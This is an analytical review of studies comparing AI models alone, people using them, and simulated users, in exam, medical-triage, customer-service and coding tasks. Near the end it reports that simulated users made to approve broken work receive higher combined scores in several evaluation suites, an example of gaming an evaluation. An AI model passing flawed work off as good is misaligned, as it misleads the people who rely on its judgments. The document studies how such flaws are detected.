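Riedl and Weidmann also report that people with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone, which the table seems to contradict. Their figures for the models alone, 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama, are averages of ChatBench's letter-only scores, weighted by the number of questions in each subject. The free-text averages, which are a fairer baseline, are 87% and 64%. Participants who went straight to the model averaged about 78% with GPT-4o and 69% with Llama, so by that comparison they did worse than GPT-4o alone and better than Llama alone. The choice of baseline may also affect Riedl and Weidmann's finding that people gained even on questions the model couldn't solve alone, because a model may fail a question when limited to one letter but solve it when a user lets it write.

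### Training a simulated user to make mistakes

*ChatBench* then had GPT-4o play the participant. GPT-4o received the exam question, wrote a first message to the tested model, and after each reply either asked something else or submitted an answer letter. *ChatBench* also trained one version of this simulated user on the real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. The training data included the answer each person finally chose, so the simulated user could learn to choose wrong answers too.

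The table compares each method's results with people's accuracy on the test questions. The error is the average gap in percentage points.

| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Error, GPT-4o | Error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 | 31 | 40 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 | 20 |
| Simulated user, untrained | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 | 23 |
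| Simulated user, trained | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 | 17 |

The untrained simulated user did no better than just giving the model the question. It got the right answer every time on far more questions than people did. An earlier simulated user with a different prompt did slightly better, at 0.50 and 0.43, but its score for Llama was still well below the free-text score.

Training clearly improved the simulated user. The simulated user's advantage over the free-text score is less certain, at least for Llama, where the correlation rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 on 124 questions. The human accuracies were rough estimates, some based on as few as five answers. Even a perfect simulation would therefore have had a correlation below 1.

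The trained version was trained on data from people using the same two models in the same five subjects. Testers usually want a forecast for a new agent, and this experiment doesn't show whether the training would carry over to one.

### Ten medical scenarios

The second study's findings on what people get from a model are less favourable. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a persistent headache, and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants had to choose a service, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

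Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went to a website they trusted, often the National Health Service's.

When the models received the full scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right service in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right service about as often as the people using the models and named a relevant condition more often, with 47% naming one, according to Heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

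This is compatible with the gains in ChatBench, because people working alone in that study had promised not to use outside tools, while the Oxford control group could use the internet. A model can help people do much better than they would without help, but no better than they would with a search engine.

### Where the diagnosis was lost

People using the models scored 60 points lower than the models did alone. In the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, so roughly 26 of those points were lost before the model named a relevant condition and 34 afterwards.

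Participants caused part of the first loss by leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that in 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

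People then had to choose among the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.21 conditions per conversation. Of these, 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 39% were relevant, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

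The 60-point gap may exaggerate the loss, though. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong conditions were not penalized, so a model that names five conditions has more chances to be right than a person who names one. The gap was about 12 points for the choice of service, where there was only one choice to make.

### Licensing questions and simulated patients

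Bean and colleagues also checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. In the first, the models answered 236 medical licensing exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. Their scores were higher than people's success rate at naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than people's success rate at choosing a service in 26. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

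The exam scores were also largely unrelated to which scenarios people found hard. But some scenarios had very few matching questions (six for tinnitus and ten for bleeding around the brain), so their exam scores could easily be off by 15 points, which weakens this evidence. An exam question also supplies the relevant facts and a set of answers to choose from, which nobody would expect from a patient's first message.

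In the second test, GPT-4o played the patient. It was given the scenario and instructed to act as someone without medical knowledge, use simple language and invent no symptoms. It consulted each model ten times about each scenario, for a total of 300 conversations.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, a little over halfway between the score of the models alone and that of people. They chose the right service in 57.3%, almost the same as the models alone, so simulating the conversation brought that estimate no closer to people's results. They also behaved too much alike, since in 26 of the 30 combinations either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did.

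Bean and colleagues tested whether the scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were also hard for people, by fitting lines that predicted people's scores from simulated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people also scored 10 points higher on average. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a service and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions.

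The slopes for choosing a service are weaker evidence against the simulation than they look. If simulated patients always score 0% or 100% and people score between 30% and 60%, the slope can't exceed 0.3, even if the simulation separates easy scenarios from hard ones perfectly. The results for naming conditions are stronger evidence against it, although with only ten scenarios per model, one model's margin of error still includes a slope of 0.5. The study tested only one short set of instructions for the simulated patient, and ChatBench suggests that training simulated users on real conversations might help.

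### Would newer models close the gap?

Both studies used models from 2024, and today's are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better too. More medical knowledge could not have helped much with naming conditions, since the models could already name them in about 95% of cases. To help users more, a newer model would have to get more information from them or explain its advice better.

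Developers can build agents to ask clarifying questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a health assistant from Google that asked one in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for an ordinary assistant. Participants brought their own health questions and preferred the new assistant in some respects, but were neutral on whether it helped them more with their goal. Their ratings also don't measure whether they understood their condition any better.

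The best evidence that the problem could persist beyond the 2024 models comes from office work. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, analysts and managers realistic tasks to do with one of 13 models or with none. Experts graded the results out of 7. On tasks such as writing reports and interpreting data, models working alone scored about half a point higher for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best model averaged more than 6. People using the models averaged about 4.35 whether their model was weak or strong, so they improved on the weak models' output but made the strongest models' output worse.

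Participants had a good reason to keep a strong answer, because a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, but perhaps they couldn't recognise one. Better models did save time, as each year of progress cut the time per task by about 8%. A static test of quality would have predicted an improvement that didn't appear, and a human study that measured only quality would not have shown the time saved.

Two studies of beginners in biology had different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%, often close to or above what the models achieved alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial in which access to models did not help beginners complete the main series of tasks. Few people in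 either group completed it, so the trial could have missed a real benefit. Still, the results fit the idea that a model's knowledge helps people more when they only have to produce an answer on a screen than when they have to do laboratory work.

The difference between letter-only and free-text scores has probably shrunk, because newer models can reason before they give a letter. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well six recent models judged the urgency of 60 written patient cases. The models scored 81.8% when they read the original wording and had to answer with a letter, and only 3.1 points lower when they read patients' everyday language and could reply freely.

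A chat app may also perform worse than the model behind it, even when no user is involved. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared recent models in their chat apps with the same models accessed through an API, the connection programmers use. The apps scored lower on most of nine benchmarks. The drop was 1.6 points for school mathematics and 11.9 for judging who was in the wrong in personal disputes.

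*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a completed trial listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, nearly repeats the Oxford design with a newer model. According to a copy of the registration on Syfrah, people were randomly assigned to use DeepSeek or a search engine, and were compared with DeepSeek alone and with doctors. The trial's results would test the objection more directly than studies of office work do.

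### Assigned tasks and final answers

Participants in the Oxford trial were given written descriptions of symptoms they did not have. Real patients are more worried, which could make them describe their symptoms more carefully or less clearly, and they can answer questions about details that a written scenario leaves out. But participants were less likely to overlook a symptom because their symptoms were written out for them. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Bean and colleagues used scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they recommend more realistic tests once models succeed with scenarios.

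Researchers have begun to test agents with real patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which doctors watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for any of the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging about safety, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot left patients better off.

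The gap between how models score alone and how people score with their help is only partly due to people ignoring correct answers. Both main studies score the person's final answer, and a developer might object that a model has arguably done its job if it names the right condition and the patient ignores it. Scoring the conversations instead would raise the Oxford result from under 34.5% to about 69%, which is still well below the 94.9% that the models achieved alone. In ChatBench, people got some questions wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone, and in most of those conversations it never gave the correct answer.

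Whether to score the final answer depends on what the agent is for. A patient who reads the right diagnosis among several wrong ones and can't tell which to believe hasn't received much help. An agent can help more by ranking its suggestions or explaining how to tell them apart. A tester who scores both the conversation and the final answer can see whether to work on the agent's questions or its explanations. In the Oxford trial, scoring the conversations alone would have missed more than half of the loss.

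## Do simulated users agree with real ones?

The simulated patients in the Oxford study and the untrained simulated user in ChatBench poorly predicted the results real users got. But each study covered only two or three models, too few to show whether testing with simulated users can distinguish good agents from bad ones.

People who say that simulated users "agree" with real ones can mean different things. They may mean that simulated users write and react like people, that agents succeed equally often with both, or that both put the same agents in the same order. Each of these can be true without the others. Here are three invented agents and two invented simulated users:

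| Agent | Success with people | With a lenient simulated user | With an odd simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 65% | 56% |
| B | 55% | 70% | 55% |
| C | 60% | 75% | 54% |

The lenient user makes every rate 15 points too high, but it ranks the agents correctly. The odd user's rates are off by only 4 points on average, but a shop that relied on them would buy the worst agent. Neither column measures whether the simulated user sounds like a customer.

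### Three film recommenders

Zhang and Balog (2020), in *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation*, wanted simulated users that respond as people would, but they formally defined success as ranking systems in the same order as real users do. If *M*(*S*, *U*) is the score of system *S* with real users and *M*(*S*, *U\**) is its score with simulated ones, then whenever *M*(*S*₁, *U*) < *M*(*S*₂, *U*), a good simulation should also give *M*(*S*₁, *U\**) < *M*(*S*₂, *U\**).

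In one study, crowdworkers asked three agents for film recommendations, and three versions of an agenda-based simulated user did the same. One score started at 20 points and lost a point for every message the user sent. With people, agent A scored 8.88, B 7.56 and C 6.04, and all three simulated users reproduced that order. The most elaborate one gave scores of 11.12, 10.65 and 9.31, which are about 2 to 3 points too high. It stopped as soon as an agent suggested a film it liked, whereas people often kept browsing.

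That version was also the most convincing. Crowdworkers who saw one of its conversations beside a real one mistook the simulated user for the human 36% of the time, compared with 27% for the simplest version. Yet it was the only version that ranked two agents in the wrong order. People ranked B above A on the share of turns with an appropriate response (86% to 83%), but this version ranked A above B.

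A three-point lead based on 25 human conversations per agent is weak evidence of a real difference. The correct rankings are also weak evidence that simulated users agree with real ones, because a random ranking of three agents would be right one time in six.

### Nine agents and 909 conversations

Dou and colleagues collected far more human data for SimulatorArena. They had 107 crowdworkers hold 909 conversations with nine agents, getting help with a mathematics problem or a piece of writing. The crowdworkers chose the problem or topic themselves, spent more than 20 minutes per conversation on average and rated the agent from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played each participant, and a later version of GPT-4o rated the agent in the simulated conversation.

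Without further guidance, GPT-4o wrote about 90 words per message to the mathematics tutor, while participants wrote about 16. Dou and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o a profile of the participant, which a language model had extracted from the real conversation. A profile could cover the length of the person's messages, how often they asked for clarification and which concepts they struggled with. With the best profiles, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings across the 27 groups of conversations rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing.

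Much of the improvement on writing tasks may have come from shorter messages. When GPT-4o received only a target length, also taken from the real conversation, the correlation was 0.71 for writing and 0.66 for tutoring. The rest of the profile therefore seems to have mattered in tutoring.

The profiles may also make the agreement look better than it would be for a new agent. Each profile came from the same conversation whose rating the simulation had to match. If a bad tutor confused a student, the profile would describe a confused student, and a simulated conversation with that tutor would probably go badly too. Dou and colleagues also tried several kinds of profile and for each task chose the kind whose results best agreed with these same human ratings.

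Someone choosing an agent needs to know how the nine agents rank, rather than the 27 groups, and the profiles had mixed effects on agreement about that ranking. In tutoring, the correlation across the nine agents fell from 0.97 without profiles to 0.88 with the best profile. In writing, it rose from 0.22 to 0.37. The clearest gain was for the quality of the finished document, which participants rated separately and for which the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.90.

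Nine agents are too few to conclude much from most of these differences. To calculate a 95% confidence interval for a correlation ρ, statisticians first convert it to *z* = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which turns 0.7 into 0.867. For a rank correlation over nine agents, the standard error of *z* is about 0.43. The interval for *z* is 0.867 ± 1.96 × 0.43, or 0.02 to 1.71, which converts back to correlations of 0.02 to 0.94. A result of 0.7 is therefore compatible with simulated users whose rankings match those of real users almost perfectly or hardly better than chance.

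For 0.77 over 27 groups, the same calculation gives a range of 0.54 to 0.89. This range is too narrow because the calculation treats the groups as independent, even though the same nine agents each appear in them three times.

The tutoring result of 0.97 is much more certain, with an interval of roughly 0.8 to 0.99. But participants' average ratings of the tutors ranged from 5.6 to 8.4, so the order was fairly easy to get right. Dou and colleagues then used their best simulated users to rank 18 agents, including newer models for which they had no human ratings. In writing, 17 of the 18 scored between 8.82 and 9.10, about as close together as the original writing agents that simulated users had ranked inaccurately.

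### A gap that the difficulty groups helped to create

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent succeeds as often with simulated users as with real ones. They used 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four tasks, and the researchers scored the results with the benchmark's usual outcome check. The US participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age bands.

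The agent succeeded with 50.0% of simulated users and 45.2% of US participants. These overall rates were fairly close, but the calibration error over six groups of tasks, from easy to hard, was 15.1 points. In the hardest group, the agent succeeded with none of the simulated users but with 30.8% of people. In a group of moderate tasks, it succeeded with 60% of simulated users and 39.0% of people.

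Part of this error comes from how the researchers formed the groups. They ran each task five times with a simulated user, grouped the tasks by number of successes, from zero to five, and picked three tasks from each group. They then used the same five runs to calculate each group's simulated success rate. If the agent failed a task all five times through bad luck, the task went into the hardest group with a simulated rate of 0%, and any success with a real person counted as an error.

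Suppose people and simulated users behave identically, and the true success rates of the available tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A task with *k* successes in five runs then has an expected true success rate of (*k* + 1)/7.

| Successes in five runs | Rate recorded for simulated users | Rate to expect in new conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 43% |
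| 3 | 60% | 57% |
| 4 | 80% | 71% |
| 5 | 100% | 86% |

The gaps average 8.6 points even though the simulated users in this example are perfect. The average would be lower, perhaps 5 points, if more of the tasks were ones that the agent nearly always or almost never completes. So the grouping could account for between a third and slightly more than half of the 15.1 points. Chance variation in the human results would also contribute.

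Some real error probably remains. The 39.0% for moderate tasks is far below the 57% this calculation predicts, though each group has only three tasks. Seshadri and colleagues could settle this by running the simulated users again and computing new rates for the same groups.

The same problem affects one of their follow-up experiments. They told the simulated user to be less polite, reran the tasks and found that 11 of the 18 moved to a different difficulty group. They take this as a sign that the groups are sensitive to the prompt. Under the assumptions above, though, repeating the original runs unchanged would also be expected to move about 11 tasks.

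The differences between groups of people are harder to dismiss. The calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent's success rate was 50.6% with the first group and 39.4% with the second, and this difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. These success rates don't depend on how the tasks were sorted. The rate with simulated users was 50.0%, and an average gap can't be smaller than the gap between the averages, so the calibration error for the second group would be at least 10.6 points under any sorting. Everyone in the first group was White and everyone in the second was Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

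Agents can also have similar success rates with simulated and real users but fail for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and decided who was responsible for each failure. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the real ones. With people, the user was usually the cause, often through a misunderstanding or by doing only part of the task. A developer who read only the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's execution and too little on helping confused customers.

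### Thirty-one simulated users and 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran all 165 of τ-bench's shop and airline tasks with three participants per task. The 451 participants talked to GPT-5.2, as did 31 simulated users, each played by a different language model. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8%.

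Zhou and colleagues think that simulated customers create an "easy mode" by giving everything the agent needs at the start and staying patient when it makes mistakes. GPT-4o's messages certainly differed from people's:

| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
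| change approach or ask for an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only those, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full sentences, said it couldn't remember its order number and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the agent brought up the wrong booking and the participant repeated "Wrong reservation". When the agent told GPT-4o that a booking was for a different trip, GPT-4o apologised but still asked to add three bags to it.

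Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated customers were about twice as polite as people and asked questions about twice as often. So there is good evidence that simulated users don't behave like people, at least in customer service.

It is less clear that this behaviour causes the difference in success rates. Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by the agent's average success with all 31 simulated users, which largely avoids the grouping problem because no single simulated user has much influence on the groups. They also compared different batches of participants with each other and got a calibration error of 8.1 points, a more sensible target for a simulated user than zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error was also 8.1, and GPT-4o's was 9.6. Yet both were among the least human in communication style, scoring 26 and 32 respectively on a scale where 100 means a perfect match. People compared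 with other people scored 87.

The reverse also happened. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest overall score for resemblance to people, but its calibration error was 11.9 points.

Success rates were lower with UserLM-8b, a simulated user that Naous and colleagues trained on real users' messages. They considered these rates more realistic but had no results from people to compare them with. In the τ-bench study, which did include people, the agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with human users. UserLM-8b's calibration error was 14.0 points, worse than GPT-4o's, and it sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. A simulated user may lower success rates because it follows its instructions poorly, not because it is more realistic. Zhou and colleagues give this explanation for the low success rates with all four specialised models they tried.

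They also tried to improve an ordinary simulated user by changing its prompt. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and messages with a long dash rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 2% for people. Expressions of emotion became rarer. The calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points, so the prompt made some of the behaviour more human but the success rates less accurate. They tested only one model and one prompt, and other prompts might do better.

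The human figure of 63.6% also has weaknesses. Participants were role-playing, and Zhou and colleagues used a language model to discard conversations in which someone had followed the instructions poorly. In a check, this filter rejected six of 40 conversations that a researcher had accepted. It probably removed some careless participants who resembled real customers, so the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

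### When the outcome check and the customer disagree

All these success rates come from the outcome check. Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had completed the task. Participants said it had in 70.6% of the conversations the check marked as failures, and they judged 33% of those it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

A 63.6% pass rate over 495 conversations means the check passed about 315 and failed about 180. Participants considered the agent successful in at most 211 of the passes and about 127 of the failures, so their verdicts matched the check's in only about half of the conversations, close to the rate expected from two coin flips.

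When a participant and the database check disagree, either could be wrong. Participants can't see the database, so if the agent says it has refunded the gift card but has actually refunded the credit card, the participant will leave satisfied and the check will correctly fail the agent. But the check accepts only one outcome, and a customer may be happy with another. Later audits have also found errors in the τ-bench tasks and answer keys.

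Correct refusals cause a different kind of disagreement. Some customers ask for things that the company's rules forbid, and a good agent explains this and changes nothing. When participants said that a policy had prevented the task, the check had passed the agent 81% of the time, so the agent had usually done what the company wanted even though the customer didn't get what they asked for.

A company should therefore decide whether it wants to measure correctness or customer satisfaction before asking whether simulated users give the same results as real ones. The check is better for finding out whether the agent files the right return. It is nearly useless for predicting whether customers will be pleased, since participants rated efficiency, smoothness and their willingness to use the agent again almost the same whether it passed or failed.

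When asked to give the customer's opinion, GPT-5.1 answered the same questionnaire as the participants and rated the experience much more generously. On the question of whether the agent seemed human, which offered the choices "no", "partially" and "yes", its answers were on average more than one step higher than people's. Participants could see some of the agent's searches and other intermediate steps, which may have made it seem more mechanical. But GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

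### Why the optimists and the critics can both be right

Dou and colleagues concluded that simulated users can be a practical alternative to human ratings, while Seshadri and colleagues concluded that they are unreliable proxies. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The favorable evidence is mostly about how agents rank, and several of the agents differed a great deal. Each critical study compared real and simulated users of a single agent, so none could test rankings. Simulated users could overstate every agent's success rate, for example giving 78% instead of about 64%, and still rank the agents correctly.

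Simulated users can distort rankings when they help some agents more than others. In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences among agents that fix software faults, using two simulated programmers. The ideal one always described the fault clearly and had the right idea about its cause. The other changed from turn to turn. It might begin with a vague complaint, blame the wrong part of the program and only later describe the fault precisely. Wu and colleagues based these changes on records of programmers using a commercial coding assistant. Only 19% of the real sessions that changed any code began in the ideal way, and fewer than 1% stayed ideal for five turns on the same fault.

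Four agents attempted 50 tasks with both simulated programmers. An agent scored 1 for fixing the fault in the first turn, less for each further turn it needed, and 0 if it hadn't succeeded after five turns.

| Agent | Ideal user | Changing user | Gain from the ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 | 0.020 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 | 0.076 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 | 0.066 |
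| Kimi-K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 | −0.042 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-6-Astra by 0.032 with the ideal user and by 0.088 with the changing one. If GPT-6-Astra had scored 0.04 higher with both users, it would have ranked first with the ideal user and second with the changing one.

The gains for individual agents are uncertain. Wu and colleagues also compared tasks that opened with a clear description and tasks that opened with a vague one, using eleven agents. DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash did better on the vague ones and Kimi-K3 on the clear ones, the opposite of what the table would suggest. These differences don't refute the table, because they had standard errors of about 0.1 and the clear and vague openings belonged to different tasks, but they make it hard to say which agents an ideal user helps most. The experiment had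 no human participants, so it shows that the choice of simulated user can change the gaps between agents, but not which gaps are correct.

To decide between the two sides, researchers would have to test many agents with both people and simulated users, on the same tasks and with the same judge. Several of the agents should be of similar quality, and the agents should differ in ways that a helpful simulated user might hide, such as whether they ask for missing details or guess them. The researchers should choose the simulated user before seeing the human results and build its profiles from people who talked to other agents.

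It would be more useful to report how often the agent in each pair that does better with simulated users also does better with people than to report a single rank correlation. Even with 40 agents, a correlation of 0.7 would have a confidence interval of about 0.49 to 0.83. Ten agents make 45 pairs. With 400 human conversations per agent and success rates around 60%, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 10 percentage points between two agents. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,600 conversations per agent. Giving every agent the same tasks would somewhat reduce the number of conversations needed in both cases.

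The researchers would also need to know how well people predict other people, which they could measure by splitting the participants in half and checking how often both halves pick the same winner. Suppose the halves agree on 80% of close pairs. Simulated users who matched the human winner nearly as often would be good enough for choosing an agent, even if they were too polite and every success rate was 15 points too high. If they matched it only 55% of the time, they would be little help to a shop choosing between the best two agents, even with a correlation of 0.9 across a mixture of strong and weak ones.

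## How can a simulated user be checked?

Comparing a simulated user with real people takes hundreds of human conversations, which is too much work to repeat for every new simulated user. Researchers have therefore looked for checks that take less work, but they disagree about what to test. Some test whether the simulated user sounds human or matches the behavior of real users as a group, while others test whether it keeps to its assigned goal or ranks agents as people do.

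### Counting and reading

*Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, 2005) compared three simulated users with 697 recorded conversations between people and four travel-booking systems. The simplest simulated user chose each move based only on the system's last move, and the most elaborate also considered its own goal. All three produced coded moves, such as giving a departure city, so the comparison did not cover wording.

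The researchers first gave each of the three simulated users part of a recorded conversation and compared its next turn with the real user's. In the best simulated user's turns, 40% of the moves matched the real user's, and it produced 33% of the moves the real user had made. These figures are hard to interpret because a real user could often have answered in several ways.

Schatzmann and colleagues then had each simulated user hold 150 conversations and compared the statistics with those of real callers. The two better simulated users came close to the real averages for conversation length and moves per turn, but their conversations varied too little in length and contained too few misunderstandings. They also completed more flight bookings than real callers, but took longer. Real callers probably hung up when progress was slow, and some asked for things the systems couldn't handle, such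 as a window seat. Part of the difference may also be due to the system used in the test. Schatzmann and colleagues didn't have the four original systems, so they built an average of them for the simulated users to talk to.

They also pointed out that such statistics are easy to game. A simulated user that always ends the conversation after the average number of turns gets a perfect score for average length.

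Human readers were less reliable than statistical measures for telling simulated users from real ones. Ai and Litman (2008), in *Assessing Dialog System User Simulation Evaluation Measures Using Human Judges*, had 30 college students read 180 conversations with a physics tutoring program and rate on a five-point scale whether the student was a human or a computer. Two judges read each conversation, and they gave the same rating 22.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random ratings. Some judges believed that humans write longer answers, and others believed that only humans admit they don't know.

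The three simulated students were hard to tell from real ones because they reused real students' sentences. When Ai and Litman pooled the ratings, the students ranked in the expected order. Judges rated 49% of the real students as probably or definitely human, compared with 43% and 41% for the two better simulated students and 20% for one that picked its sentences at random, ignoring the question. Only the random one differed significantly from the real students.

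Someone reading a single transcript can't see that 150 conversations are all about the same length, which may be why simple counts worked in 2005 and readers struggled in 2008. But a count can look right even if the individual conversations make no sense.

*MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the judge. The model compares a real conversation with a simulated version of it and picks the one whose user sounds more human. If it picks the simulated user half the time, it is doing no better than chance at distinguishing them.

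In one experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet played people looking for information. When it had a full description of what the person wanted, the judge chose it over the real person as the more human 62% of the time. When it had only a topic of a few words, this rose to 84%, but a separate rating of how closely it resembled that particular person fell slightly, from 0.21 to 0.19 out of 1. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, so both models sounded more human to the judge when they had less information about the person they were playing. A rate of 84% is a bad sign in any case, because it means the judge is wrong about how real people sound.

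The resemblance rating also depends on which model is the judge. When GPT-4o simulated the user, the average rating ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 across judges, and GPT-4o itself gave the highest.

### Keeping to the goal

A simulated user that sounds human but asks for the wrong thing can make a good agent fail its evaluation. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* gives an example from sessions in which people made things such as apps, games and designs with an agent. The real user wanted to start a YouTube channel with free AI tools and settled on alternate history as the topic. The simulated user chose internet mysteries instead and asked for a logo for "Ghosts in the Network".

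The simulated user got full marks on two earlier measures, presumably because it was still starting a YouTube channel. Zhou and colleagues' new measure, which compares the simulated conversation with the real one, showed a major change of goal.

This verdict may be wrong. The real user seems to have picked alternate history from the agent's suggestions, and might have picked something else if another agent had suggested it. Profiles can also mistake an agent's choices for the user's requirements. In another session, the user asked for speech software that runs on an ordinary processor, and the agent chose two particular programs. The language model that wrote the user's profile then listed those two programs as requirements. A simulated user with this profile could reject a new agent's equally good choice.

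Schatzmann and colleagues noted that nobody can know a user's true goal from a recording, because people may change what they want when they find out what a system can do.

### Recovering a known ranking

A tester who mainly wants to choose between agents can skip these questions and check whether the simulated user reproduces a ranking based on real people. Kim and colleagues had their simulated programmer, SWE-WhatIf, work with five models on 58 tasks. The resulting ranking agreed with a public ranking from real users' coding sessions on nine of the ten pairs of models. The published ranking from SWE-Together, another test with simulated programmers, agreed with the public ranking on eight.

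With only five models, a random order would match at least nine pairs about 4% of the time and at least eight pairs about 12% of the time. The result for SWE-WhatIf is probably not luck, but a lead of one pair is too small to show that it is the better of the two. Success with these five models also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking for a new model that behaves differently, for example by asking many more questions.

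### Ten kinds of damage

Zhou and colleagues tested the checks themselves in November 2026 by damaging simulated users in known ways and measuring whether their scores fell.

In one session, for example, the real user wanted a court petition. In the undamaged version, GPT-5.6 Terra plays this user from a profile, starting with the original first message and files. The damaged version has the same first message, files and agent, but its profile describes a user who wants a case-analysis report. The simulated user's later messages therefore push the agent towards the wrong document, and a good measure should score this version lower.

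The researchers subtract the damaged score from the undamaged one for each session and average the differences. If the 95% confidence interval for the average is entirely above zero, they count the damage as detected. Pairing the scores by session keeps differences between sessions from hiding the damage. For example, a damaged user might score 0.8 in a short, easy session while an undamaged one scores 0.7 in a long, difficult session. For measures that describe a whole group of conversations, the researchers compare sets of 100 damaged and 100 undamaged conversations from the same sessions, and repeat this with 200 random samples.

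They applied ten kinds of damage and adapted the measures of four earlier studies. These are the results for three of them:

| What the damaged user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent | missed | missed | missed |
| Stays dissatisfied however good the work is | detected | detected | detected |
| Approves broken work | detected | missed | missed |
| Stops early | missed | missed | detected |
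| States every requirement at the start | detected | detected | detected |
| Pursues a different goal | missed | detected | missed |
| Forgets firm requirements | missed | missed | detected |
| Writes in a different style | detected | missed | detected |
| Switches language | detected | detected | missed |
| Helps the agent find its programming errors | detected | detected | detected |

Of the ten kinds of damage, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six and VISTA detected five. The fourth set of measures, from the τ-bench study with 31 simulated users, detected none. A new suite by Zhou and colleagues detected all ten, but the three suites in the table together detected all except favouritism.

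### Scores that rose

"Detected" means only that at least one measure in a suite fell, and others may have risen. SimulatorArena counts as detecting users who approve broken work because a rating of their writing fell slightly, even though its combined score rose. When the researchers compared whole groups, users who approved broken work almost always got higher combined scores than undamaged users in all three suites.

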